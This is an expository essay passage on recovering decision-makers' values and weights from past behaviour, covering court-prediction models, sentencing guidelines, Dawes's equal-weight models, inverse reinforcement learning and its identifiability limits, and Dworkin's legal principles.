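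These weren't forecasts in McFadden's sense, because the Court had already decided the cases that Kort predicted. A researcher who can look up the outcomes may choose facts that happen to fit them, even without meaning to. After a critic attacked his mathematics, Kort wrote in *Reply to Fisher's Mathematical Analysis of Supreme Court Decisions* (1958) that he had offered the formula only as an approximation. His main aim had been to show that the Court was consistent in an area where legal doctrine treated each case as unique.

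Even a perfect formula for these cases would have stopped working in 1963, when the Supreme Court held in *Gideon v Wainwright* that states must provide a lawyer for any poor defendant charged with a serious crime. The Court replaced the balancing exercise with a rule, rather than adjusting the weights in Kort's formula, so a defendant's youth or education no longer affected whether he should have had a lawyer.

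In 1984, the political scientist Jeffrey Segal applied a statistical model to another area of law, the Supreme Court's decisions from 1962 to 1981 on police searches. The model, a close relative of the logit model, used facts such as whether police had searched a home or a car and whether they had a warrant. Segal found much more order in the decisions than legal scholars had, who largely agreed that they were a mess. Nearly all the facts counted in the expected direction, and the Court was more favourable to the federal government than to the states.

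Studies like these mostly explained decisions that the Court had already made. Martin, Quinn and colleagues note in *Competing Approaches to Predicting Supreme Court Decision Making* that lawyers and political scientists had seldom tried to predict the Court's decisions, although political scientists routinely forecast presidential elections. For *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project*, the same team collected predictions from legal specialists and a statistical model before oral argument in every case argued in the Court's 2002 term. The model correctly predicted whether the Court would uphold or overturn the lower court's decision in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent for the specialists.

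The Court usually overturns around two-thirds or more of the decisions it reviews, so a forecaster who always guessed "overturn" would also have beaten the specialists. The model beat that guess by much less than it beat the specialists. It used general characteristics of each case, such as the lower court that had decided it and the type of party appealing, but had no terms for the merits of the legal arguments. The specialists could consider those merits and still did worse. So we can predict a court fairly well with a model and still learn hardly anything from it about how the judges weigh liberty against security.

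### Turning past sentences into guidelines

The US Sentencing Commission used past decisions to write guidelines for new ones. Congress created it in 1984, partly because federal judges were giving very different sentences for similar crimes. According to its guidelines manual, the Commission began with data on past sentencing, including 10,000 reports prepared for sentencing, to find out which distinctions between crimes had mattered in practice. The guidelines took effect in 1987. They place each offence on one of 43 levels and each offender in one of six categories of criminal history, which together determine a range of months in prison. Facts such as the use of a gun or a large financial loss raise the offence level.

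The Commission departed from past practice on economic crimes such as fraud, tax evasion and insider trading. It thought judges had given probation too often for these crimes, so it set at least short prison terms for many of them. It treated the record as good evidence for most weights but as mistaken about others, and it needed its own view of how serious fraud was to decide which weights to correct.

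Pooling the judges' sentences was part of the purpose. Suppose half the judges used to give two years for a certain robbery and half gave six. If the aim is for similar offenders to get similar sentences, a figure between the two, such as four years, may be a reasonable compromise, even though it matches no judge's practice and would have mispredicted every past sentence.

The guidelines also affected later sentences. Judges generally had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Someone who estimated the weight of a gun or a previous conviction from sentences in those years would recover a good part of the Commission's table, and learn much less about how judges would have weighed these factors without it.

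### Do the exact weights matter?

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found that people can often predict well without estimating weights. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares several ways of combining the same information, including the judgements of people with some training, fitted weights, equal weights and random weights. For the equal and random weights, Dawes first put all the measures on a common scale and gave each one the right sign, so that higher test scores, for example, always raised the predicted grades.

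In one of his examples, a researcher asked people in 42 couples to record how often they made love and how often they argued. All 12 of the unhappy couples argued more often than they made love, but only two of the 30 happy couples did. Harford (2026) retells this in *The surprising power of simple predictions* as a case where an "absurdly simple" theory fitted the evidence.

The table gives Dawes's results for four larger comparisons, as correlations between predictions and outcomes. A correlation of 1 would mean the predictions were perfect, and 0 that they were useless.

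| What people tried to predict | Human judges | Model of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis in psychiatric patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
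| Later ratings of Oregon students by their teachers | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat fitted weights in every row but the first. Dawes says that an analyst may need 15 or 20 observations per measure before fitted weights do better on new cases, which explains most of the pattern. The psychiatric study had 861 patients and 11 scores, or about 78 patients per score. The Illinois study had 90 students and 10 measures, or nine per measure. The last study was close to that threshold. The camera board's clerk has five decisions, and by this standard she would need 45 to 60 to fit three weights.

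The second column of results comes from *policy capturing*, fitting an additive rule to a person's judgements and using the rule in their place. Dawes traces the idea to a 1923 article by Henry Wallace, later US vice-president, on "what is on the corn judge's mind". In all four comparisons, the rule did better than the judges it was based on. Individually, 26 of 29 clinical psychologists did worse than the models of their own judgements.

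Dawes could find only one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74 per cent of the time and their models 72 per cent. When another researcher rescaled the financial ratios used in the models, most of the models did better than the officers they were based on. Predictions from the ratio of assets to liabilities alone were right 80 per cent of the time.

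Random weights did slightly better than the judges' weights in three of the four rows, and almost as well in the first. This counts against an early explanation that a model extracts the judge's underlying policy and removes the day-to-day variation, because the judges' weights should then have done better. The models seem to have gained from applying the same rule every time and weighting each measure in the right direction, and hardly at all from the judges' views about how much each measure mattered.

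Equal weights helped Denver choose a bullet for its police in the 1970s. The police wanted one that was more likely to stop someone from shooting back, but critics said the proposed bullet caused worse injuries. Two researchers asked policy-makers to name the considerations that mattered, and had ballistics experts score the available bullets on each. The policy-makers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the considerations equally. The city council accepted the bullet that scored highest.

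Equal weights were a good way to end the argument, and Dawes presents the result as a success for them. But any positive weights would have ranked the winning bullet above the old one, because it had more stopping power and was less likely to injure people. All but eight of the bullets were beaten by another bullet on stopping power and harm together. The choice therefore depended largely on the experts' scores, and we can't infer from the council's decision how many extra injuries it would have accepted to protect its officers better.

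### When attributes stop moving together

Equal weights work because large changes in the weights often make little difference to the predictions. Dawes takes two rules that disagree about which of two measures matters more. One counts the second measure double (X + 2Y) and the other counts the first double (2X + Y). If the measures are unrelated, the two rules' scores still have a correlation of 0.80. But he notes that this kind of agreement depends on the measures not being negatively related. We can calculate how far it does:

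| Correlation between X and Y | Correlation between the two rules' scores |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.80 |
| −0.5 | 0.50 |
| −0.8 | 0 |

In the first row, an analyst who had the two weights the wrong way round would hardly notice, because swapping them barely changes the scores. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that the weights are correct. If the relationship between the measures then reversed, as in the last row, the rule with the swapped weights would become useless, even though the decision-maker's values hadn't changed.

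A reversal like this could easily happen to the camera board. Suppose that every scheme in its record stored footage for one week per camera, so a scheme with three cameras kept it for three weeks. One clerk measures intrusion as twice the number of cameras plus the number of weeks. Another measures it as the number of cameras plus twice the number of weeks. Both give every past scheme the same score, so they predict the past votes equally well. Then a company proposes six cameras for live viewing, with no recording. The first clerk scores the intrusion at 12 and the second at 6. If the board has never accepted an intrusion above 9, the first clerk will advise it to refuse and the second will see no objection, even if both have predicted every past vote correctly. One past ruling on a scheme with many cameras and little storage would have helped them more than another fifty in which cameras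 and storage increased together.

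## Recovering what an agent values from its behaviour over time

All the methods so far treat each decision as separate from the ones before and after it. But suppose the camera board has £50,000 to spend each year. In March it rejects a good scheme that costs £40,000, because it expects a better one in July. An analyst who looked only at the March vote would wrongly conclude that the board puts a heavy weight on cost.

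Inverse reinforcement learning deals with decisions that affect later ones. It describes the decision-maker's position in four parts:

- The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as how much money is left and which cameras are already up.
- The *actions* are the choices available in that state.
- The *dynamics* are the probabilities of ending up in each possible next state, given the current state and the action.
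- The *reward* is a score for each step.

A *policy* is a rule for what the agent does in each state. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as the same reward now.

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward and looks for the policy that earns the highest total over time. Researchers call the observed agent the *expert*, even if it performs badly, and the records of its behaviour *demonstrations*.

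Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so finding the reward means finding the weights. The expected total reward for a course of action is then the sum of each weight times the expected amount of its feature. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of motorway driving, where people trade off speed, distance from the car in front, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they didn't believe they could write down the weights with any confidence.

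Copying an expert is simpler than inferring the expert's reward, but the usual argument for inferring the reward is that it should still apply when circumstances change. If a road closes, a driver's old route is useless, but his preference for fast roads with few turns still helps to choose a new one. Arora and Doshi repeat this argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who held that even a slight change in the environment can stop a policy from working without changing the reward. That is true of the driver's actual reward, but it may not be true of the one an analyst infers.

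### Why a reward of zero explains any behaviour

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out which rewards make a given policy optimal. Suppose a night guard chooses each hour between standing at the gate and sitting in his hut, and he always chooses the gate. His policy is optimal if the reward for an hour at the gate is at least as high as the reward for an hour in the hut. With more states and uncertain outcomes, every alternative action in every state gives an inequality of this kind, and the rewards that make the policy optimal are those that satisfy all the inequalities.

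Rewards of 5 for the gate and −3 for the hut fit the guard's behaviour, as do 0.001 and 0, or 0 and 0. If both rewards are zero, every policy earns the same total, so the one he follows is as good as any other. A reward of zero therefore explains any behaviour, as does any other constant reward. The board's clerk avoided this problem with her first four schemes because she required approved schemes to score above zero and rejected ones below it. An equally strict rule for the guard would exclude zero, but it would still allow a preference for the gate of one thousandth of a point.

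Ng and Russell suggest choosing, from the rewards that fit, one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. If rewards must lie between −1 and 1, this gives 1 for the gate and −1 for the hut. The clerk could have chosen her weights in the same way, by making the old decisions as clear-cut as the record allowed. Both methods exaggerate slight preferences, so a guard who slightly prefers the gate will appear to strongly dislike the hut.

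### Matching what the expert achieves

Abbeel and Ng found a way to perform as well as the expert without knowing the weights. Suppose the guard averages four hours at the gate and four hours on patrol each night. Any other plan with the same averages earns the same total as his, whatever weights he puts on the gate and on patrolling. So a learner only has to match the averages:

1. Start with any policy and calculate how much of each feature it produces on average.
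2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin.
3. If that margin is tiny, stop.
4. Otherwise, find the best policy for those weights, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

At the end, the learner mixes the policies on the list so that their combined averages come as close as possible to the expert's. Abbeel and Ng prove that the procedure always finishes and that, with enough demonstrations, the learner does nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own unknown standard. With 64 features and a reward of at most 1 per step, their formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations to be 95 per cent sure that the learner's total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than a tenth of the largest possible total. This is a worst-case figure, and fewer may be enough.

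Abbeel and Ng say that their method may not recover the expert's reward. It uses the weights in step 2 only to find the next policy. This limitation hardly matters if the aim is a machine that drives as well as a person on the same roads, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know how the person trades speed against safety.

The guarantee also depends on the additive rule. The learner mixes policies by choosing one at random at the start and keeping to it. In the guard example, the learner might spend half its nights entirely at the gate and the other half entirely on patrol. Its average matches the guard's four hours of each, so the two plans score equally under the additive rule. But the learner's plan would be worse for a town that wanted somebody at the gate for part of every night.

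### The maximum-entropy method

Many policies, and many mixtures of them, can match the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose between them by taking the probabilities that are as spread out as possible while still matching the expert's averages. (*Entropy* measures how spread out they are.) The result favours no path over another unless the features give a reason to. When actions have certain outcomes, it gives this formula:

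probability of a path = e^(weighted total for the path) ÷ the sum of e^(weighted total) over all paths

This is the logit formula with whole paths as the options. It assumes the expert sometimes takes a worse path through random error, but does so less often the worse the path is. To fit the weights, a computer compares how much of each feature the expert's paths contain with how much the model predicts. If the expert uses more main roads than predicted, the computer raises the weight on main roads. It stops when the two amounts agree for every feature.

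Treating whole paths as the options gives different results from modelling one choice at a time. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good routes from A to B. One branches off at the first junction, and the other two separate later. A model that splits the probability at each junction gives the first route 50 per cent and the other two 25 per cent each. The maximum-entropy model gives each route a third. However, like the logit formula, it counts near copies as separate options. If a route has two versions that differ only in which side of a square the driver takes, it counts as two options and gets twice the share.

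The researchers tested the method on taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS data from 25 drivers over 12 weeks gave about 13,000 trips on a network of over 300,000 road segments. The 22 features covered road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. After discarding trips that were too short, too circular or too noisy, the researchers fitted the weights on a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points.

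| Method | Share of distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Largest margin over other routes | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| One choice at a time | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

So the learned weights predicted routes better than assuming that drivers take the fastest one, by about six percentage points of distance. The same weights worked for test trips with their own starting points and destinations, which shows modest transfer. But the test trips used the same roads and drivers as the trips the weights were learned from, and the researchers fitted one set of weights for all 25 drivers. We can't tell from these results whether the weights would work in a city with tolls or trams.

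The 2008 method handles uncertain outcomes only approximately, by assuming that chance has little effect on behaviour. A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, lets the agent's choices depend on what has happened so far but not on chance events still to come. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called it the most popular formulation at the time.

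### Two features that always go together

Suppose every path in the park has two lamps for each emergency phone, and the guard prefers paths with more of both. We want to infer how much weight he gives to each phone and each lamp.

| | Weights (3, 0) | Weights (−1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old path: 1 phone, 2 lamps | 3 + 0 = 3 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| Old path: 2 phones, 4 lamps | 6 + 0 = 6 | −2 + 8 = 6 |
| New path: 1 phone, no lamps | 3 | −1 |

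The guard on the left likes phones and doesn't care about lamps, while the guard on the right likes lamps and dislikes phones. Both behave identically on every old path. Any other pair of weights also fits this behaviour if the phone weight plus twice the lamp weight equals 3. When the town builds a path with a phone and no lamps, the guard on the left will seek it out and the guard on the right will avoid it.

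The clerks who measured intrusion by cameras and by weeks of storage had a similar problem, but they agreed that both were bad. Here the record doesn't determine whether a phone counts for or against a path.

### Rewards that cancel out in one environment

When decisions follow one another, a reward can be ambiguous even if no two features vary together. Suppose the guard usually walks from the gate over a footbridge to the playground, checks it, and walks back to the gate. Assume no discounting, and zero reward for walking back or standing at the gate.

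| Step | The guard's real reward | Another reward that fits |
|---|---|---|
| At the gate, walk towards the bridge | 0 | 5 |
| On the bridge, walk on to the playground | 0 | −5 |
| At the playground, check it | 3 | 3 |
| Total for the round | 3 | 3 |

In the right-hand column, the guard gains five points for heading to the bridge and loses them when he leaves it. The two entries cancel on every round, so the same behaviour is best under both rewards.

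Then the council locks the bridge at night, and a guard who walks towards it stays at the gate. Under his real reward, he takes a longer path to the playground. An agent that maximised the other reward would keep walking towards the locked bridge all night, collecting five points each time, because it would never get onto the bridge and so never lose them.

Researchers call this kind of change to a reward *potential shaping*. It gives each state a bonus and adjusts the reward for each step:

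new reward = old reward + (discount factor × bonus of the next state) − (bonus of the current state)

If the rule gives the bonus only when the guard actually reaches the bridge, the bonuses cancel in any environment. But recording a reward for each state and action, as in the table, causes a problem because "walk towards the bridge" then keeps a bonus calculated from the old dynamics.

We might therefore make the reward depend on where the agent ends up. This introduces another ambiguity, which Skalse and Abate (2023) describe in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. If an action can have several outcomes, we can raise the reward for one and lower the reward for another without changing the action's average reward. Suppose half the park's alarms are real and half are false. The guard always checks them, though he could instead drink tea, which is worth 3 to him.

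| | Real alarm | False alarm | Average when 50% are real | Average when 90% are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes catching intruders | 10 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Likes a quiet walk | 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| A more extreme case | −90 | 100 | 5 | −71 |

All three guards put down their tea in the old park, but only the one who likes catching intruders would do so in a park where 90 per cent of alarms are real. With more extreme numbers, we can make the last column as high or low as we like while keeping the average in the old park at 5. An outcome that never happened in the old environment could have any reward, because it never entered an average. So we can know behaviour in one environment perfectly and still have no idea what the right behaviour is in another, even when only the odds differ.

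### What a second environment adds

Mathematicians have worked out how much we can learn from watching someone in more than one environment. Most of the results assume that the expert makes random errors of the maximum-entropy kind and that the reward depends on state and action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, among others, with showing that observing such an expert in one environment determines the reward up to potential shaping. The random errors help because how often the guard takes a worse path indicates how much worse he thinks it is, whereas an expert who never erred would show only which action is best.

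Cao and colleagues also showed in 2021 that two environments can fix the reward up to a constant, which is all we need for transfer to any other dynamics. The two must differ enough that the only change hidden in both is to add the same amount to every reward. For the guard, a few nights with the bridge locked would rule out the bonus for walking towards it, because he would go round by the path. The result assumes:

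- The expert has the same reward in both environments.
- The analyst knows the dynamics of both.
- The expert's random errors follow the assumed formula.
- The analyst knows exactly how likely the expert is to take each action in each state.

The last assumption is the least realistic, since we only see a limited number of choices. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how much depends on it with an example of two rooms and two buttons. The expert earns a point for every step it spends in room 1. In one environment, the expert has a 75 per cent chance of being in room 0 next, whichever button it presses. In the other, the chance is 25 per cent, but pressing one of the buttons in room 0 raises it slightly.

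The buttons make almost no difference in either environment, so the expert presses them almost at random. An expert who *lost* a point for every step in room 1 would behave almost the same way. The two environments are formally different enough, even if that one button has only a tiny effect, but an analyst with a limited number of demonstrations could easily conclude that the expert dislikes room 1. In a third environment, where one button lets the agent stay in room 1 and the other makes it leave, an agent with that reward would usually leave the room the expert wanted to be in.

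Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how different two environments are. If the environments differ enough, a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal will transfer to any dynamics with limited loss. For a single environment, they prove only that the reward will transfer to small changes in its dynamics. Similarly, the camera board's habits in ordinary years are a fair guide to a year with a slightly smaller budget, but a poor guide to one in which the government pays for everything.

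### Choosing where to watch

If we can choose the conditions in which the expert acts, we can learn the reward from fewer demonstrations. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments. It first tries each one in turn until it has a rough estimate of the weights, then requests each new demonstration in the environment that would most reduce its remaining uncertainty.

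They prove that the worst loss across the listed environments then roughly halves each time the number of demonstrations doubles. Adding redundant environments to the list lengthens the opening phase but doesn't slow this decline. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the analyst knows how random the expert's choices are.

For an environment that isn't on the list, the loss has a second part that more demonstrations can't reduce. It comes from aspects of the reward that none of the listed environments reveals. For example, if every park on the list has two lamps for each phone, the learner can't determine what the guard would do on a path with a phone and no lamps, whichever parks it chooses.

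In one experiment, the learner could choose which of 100 small mazes to watch the expert in. After 20 demonstrations, it did as well as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did after 100. It often chose mazes whose goals were walled off. An expert that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the places that aren't goals. So people can reveal something about their values even when they can't get what they want.

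In another experiment, Villin and colleagues used randomly generated environments. They tested each method after 100 demonstrations, on 1,000 new environments. The figures are the worst loss, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training list.

| Method | Training environments all about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| Choose actively from the start | 2.9 | 12.6 |
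| Try each in turn, then choose actively | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Try each in turn throughout | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Infer a reward from one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| Copy the expert from one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |

The last two rows count against the usual argument for inferring rewards. With demonstrations from only one environment, the inferred reward did worse in new environments than plain copying. The benefit came from seeing demonstrations in varied environments. When the environments on the list were all about equally different, it made little difference whether the learner chose among them or went through them in turn. The opening phase that the proof requires was also unnecessary in practice. All these environments were tiny, with at most 49 states, and the simulated experts behaved exactly as the method assumes.

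Other recent work deals with cases where we cannot choose the environments. Villin and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Hao, van der Laan and others that gives guarantees for transfer from one environment to one particular target, provided that the demonstrations cover the situations that will come up in the target. They also cite work from the same year by Lazzati and Metelli on experts who make no random errors. Lazzati and Metelli accept that the reward remains ambiguous and look for one that will do reasonably well whichever candidate is correct.

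The clerk can't lock a bridge to see what the board does, but she can ask its members to judge invented schemes. Villin and colleagues' results suggest that she should choose schemes that separate features which have always appeared together, even if no company would propose them.

### Values or mistakes?

Random errors tend to average out over many choices, but systematic ones don't. Suppose the guard falls asleep at three o'clock on four nights out of five. A logit model with μ set to 1 will estimate that he values sleep about 1.4 points more than watching the park. Data from more nights will make this estimate more precise, but won't correct it if he wants very much to stay awake.

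Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can never tell us which parts of it are mistakes. They split a person into a reward and a *planner*, which is whatever turns the reward into behaviour, including all the person's biases and failures. We see only the behaviour that the two produce together. For any reward at all, some planner would turn it into the behaviour we saw. Here are four ways to explain the guard:

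| What he values | How he plans |
|---|---|
| A safe park, and his comfort a little | Sensibly, but he can't stay awake at three |
| Doing exactly what he does, moment by moment | Perfectly |
| *Not* doing what he does | Perfectly badly: he always picks the worst action |
| Nothing | He follows a fixed routine whatever he values |

All four predict the same behaviour every night. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst already knows everything the person would do, so further observation can't distinguish them. Even a cautious policy doesn't guarantee a small loss. They cite an earlier result that any policy an agent adopts on the person's behalf will, under some possible reward, have a loss at least half as large as the worst possible.

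Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't solve this problem by preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit the same data. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Suppose the shortest program that produces the guard's behaviour is 10,000 characters long. A program for the sensible explanation would also produce his behaviour if we added a short instruction to run the planner on the reward, so it can't be much shorter than 10,000 characters. The three silly explanations add only a line or two to the program for his behaviour, so they are about as short as any explanation can be. The sensible one is probably longer, because it also has to specify which parts of his behaviour are mistakes.

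Simplicity can't rule out a complete reversal of the guard's values either. We can take the sensible explanation, put a minus sign in front of everything the guard values, and add a planner that cancels the minus sign. The new explanation predicts the same behaviour, but now the guard wants the park to be unsafe and fails every night to make it so. Written as a program, it is only a few characters longer than the original.

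Armstrong and Mindermann point out a loophole in the proof. The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. They exclude such languages as unreasonable, but there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language. The loophole probably doesn't matter much, since anyone designing a language to favour the sensible explanation would already have to know which explanation that was.

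If we only want to predict what the guard will do, we can ignore the problem. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, makes the general point that when two theories will always make the same predictions, we can use either, and which is more probable doesn't matter in practice. But a town that wants to *help* the guard must decide whether to bring him coffee or a pillow.

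The natural reply is that we know, before we start watching people, that they get tired, forget things and give in to temptation, and that hardly anyone pursues the opposite of what they want. The guard may also tell us that he is ashamed of falling asleep. Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this. They say that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond the behaviour itself. They call these *normative assumptions* and think simple ones could be enough.

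The argument also applies to what the guard says, because speaking is behaviour. A guard who wants an unsafe park and always picks the worst action for that goal would also say he was ashamed. We can treat his words as evidence only if we assume that people usually mean what they say, but that is a mild assumption we rely on every day.

So the argument shows that we need some assumption about how people go wrong, but not that a good one is hard to find. How much this matters depends on the case. Nobody will seriously suggest that the camera board is trying to make the town dangerous. But suppose it regularly approves schemes with high running costs in later years. Its members may care less about those years, or they may forget to look at the second page of the budget. We can't tell which from the votes, and reasonable people could disagree. An adviser who thinks the members forgot should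 remind the new board of the later costs, while one who thinks they chose to discount those costs should keep giving them little weight.

Researchers have tried several ways to build in assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann describe how Evans and others specified particular biases in advance, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred their strength together with the person's preferences. Another approach is to learn people's typical mistakes from tasks where we already know what they want, then allow for the same mistakes elsewhere. This assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both settings. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that in 2019 Shah and colleagues tested methods that learn the mistakes from data and found significant practical difficulties.

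### When the model of the agent is wrong

Any model of how people turn values into behaviour will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023) study when such errors are harmless. They count an inferred reward as good enough if it is *equivalent* to the true one, for example because both rank all policies in the same order. They prove that a wrong model is harmless exactly when it would have predicted the person's real behaviour from some reward equivalent to the true one. The result assumes unlimited data and a model that would find an equivalent reward if it were correct.

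A wrong figure for μ, the logit model's measure of consistency, makes all the guard's inferred weights too large or too small by the same factor, so the analyst will still give him good advice.

An analyst who misjudges how patient someone is can infer the opposite of what he prefers. Suppose the guard can take a short break now, worth 6 to him, or wait an hour for a longer one worth 10. He is impatient and values anything an hour away at half, so the long break is worth only 5 to him now and he takes the short one. If the analyst assumes he doesn't discount, she will infer that he prefers short breaks to long ones. If he could have either break immediately, she would choose the wrong one for him.

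Other results deal with models that are only slightly wrong. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantees to experts who don't quite fit the model, with an extra loss proportional to how far the expert falls short of the best policy. Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that the known features don't fully capture, with an extra loss proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss. Both results limit how badly the learner performs, but neither guarantees that the inferred weights will be nearly right. In the two-room example, a slight habit of favouring one button could make the expert appear to dislike the room it wants to be in.

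Experiments suggest that better models of people help. According to Skalse and Abate's 2024 paper, Chan and colleagues tried many models from psychology in 2021 and confirmed that a wrong model can produce large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the model improves. Other researchers have replaced the usual assumption of steady discounting with the assumption that people are especially impatient about the near future, or have allowed for risk aversion.

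An analyst can also be wrong about which options the person had. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that this mistake is sometimes catastrophic. Suppose the camera board's files contain two schemes for the same car park, identical except that one costs half as much, and the board approved the expensive one. The clerk would struggle to explain the vote unless the board prefers to spend more. If the cheaper supplier had gone out of business the week before, the vote is no evidence of how the board weighs cost. But she would have to look outside the record of votes to learn that the supplier had closed.

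## Whether past law fixes the weight of legal principles

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we can infer people's values from their behaviour only if we add normative assumptions. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether the same is true of courts, that is, whether past decisions settle how much a legal principle weighs or each judge has to supply part of the weight from their own morality.

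A *legal principle* is a general standard that counts towards a decision without settling it. Dworkin contrasted principles with rules. If a rule says that anyone who drives above 55 miles an hour must pay $200, a driver who does so must pay. A principle can be outweighed in one case and still count in the next. Dworkin also held that principles bind judges, so when no rule settles a case, a judge must decide for the side with the weightier principles. His main opponent, H.L.A. Hart, thought that judges had discretion in such cases.

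### The grandson who poisoned his grandfather

Dworkin's best-known example is *Riggs v Palmer*, decided by New York's highest court in 1889. Waldron (2025) retells the story in *Back to Principles*, a set of lectures that returns to Dworkin's early work. Francis Palmer, a farmer, died in 1882 after drinking rum laced with strychnine, and a jury convicted his grandson Elmer of second-degree murder. Palmer's will left Elmer the farm, and no statute said that a murderer couldn't inherit from his victim. Two of Elmer's aunts sued to stop him and lost in the lower courts, but the highest court found for them.

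Judge Earl, writing for the majority, relied on old common-law maxims, including "No one shall be permitted to profit by his own fraud". Judge Gray dissented because the legislature had laid down exactly how people could make and change wills.

Waldron points out that this case was easy under the rules alone, since the will was valid, but the principle made it hard. The majority had to judge that, in the circumstances, the principle outweighed the reasons for applying the statute as written. The dissent was also supported by principles, such as predictability and the idea that the law should spell out punishments in advance.

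The ruling shows that the principle against profiting from wrongdoing outweighs predictability when a murderer claims under his victim's will, but not by how much. We also can't assume that the principle always wins. As Dworkin noted, someone who trespasses on land openly for long enough can become its legal owner, and so profits from a wrong.

It is also unclear what the principle is. Judge Earl's maxims cover fraud, wrong, iniquity and crime, and Waldron stresses that principles have no official wording. Legislatures that later wrote this one into statute had to consider whether it covered every degree of homicide, and whether a woman who kills an abusive husband should lose her share of the matrimonial property as well as any gift in his will. "Nobody may acquire property by crime" seems to count against her, but "nobody may profit from a wicked act" may not. Anyone estimating the principle's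 weight from past cases must first choose a wording, and that choice affects which cases are evidence.

### Two ways to find principles in past decisions

Perry (1997), in *Two Models of Legal Principles*, distinguishes two accounts of how a moral principle becomes a legal one.

In the *rationalisation model*, a judge takes the settled rules as given and looks for the principles that would best justify them. Dworkin adopted this view in the 1970s. The principles have to fit much of the settled law but not all of it, so the judge can treat some old decisions as mistakes. They needn't be the principles the judge thinks are morally correct, because some of the rules they have to justify may be bad.

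In the *primacy model*, which Perry prefers for the common law, a judge starts from the moral reasoning earlier courts actually gave. She presumes it was correct and departs from it only if she is confident enough that it was wrong. She needs more confidence if the precedent is old and has survived many challenges, or if she wants to make a large change. She needs less if the existing law seems to cause great injustice.

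In Perry's example, a court must decide whether to order a pregnant woman addicted to drugs into treatment. Judge Jasper hears the first such case, in which the drug creates a serious risk of severe brain damage to the child. He orders treatment because he thinks that the community has an interest in protecting potential human life and that this interest outweighs the woman's autonomy. Judge Julia, who doubts Jasper's reasoning, then hears a case with only a remote risk of some hearing loss.

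- Under the rationalisation model, Julia keeps Jasper's rule but looks for the best justification of it. She thinks it more plausible that the fetus is a person than that the community has the interest Jasper described, so the personhood of the fetus becomes the legal principle.
- Under the primacy model, Julia keeps Jasper's reason unless she is sure enough that he was wrong. If she has to think him *clearly* wrong and doesn't, the community's interest remains the legal principle.

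In both versions Julia refuses to order treatment, because the woman's autonomy outweighs a remote risk. An analyst who knew only the two outcomes couldn't tell which principle the law now contained, let alone its weight.

Jasper might also have written that the community's interest would justify treatment even when the risk was remote. Julia may need to be only *fairly* confident to correct him on that, since keeping his principle but reducing its weight is a smaller change. So under the primacy model, later judges start from the earlier judge's estimate of the weight and can revise it if they disagree strongly enough.

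Perry thinks that Dworkin's 1967 article was closer to the primacy model. It described precedent as a set of conservative principles that a judge weighs against the case for change. Dworkin had a reason to move away from that model. If principles were only moral, Hart could say that judges who used them had gone beyond the law. If they were legal because lawyers customarily used them, Hart could count them under his theory as one more product of custom. Principles that best justify the settled law avoid both objections because they are partly moral and partly tied to what courts have done.

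### The argument from fit

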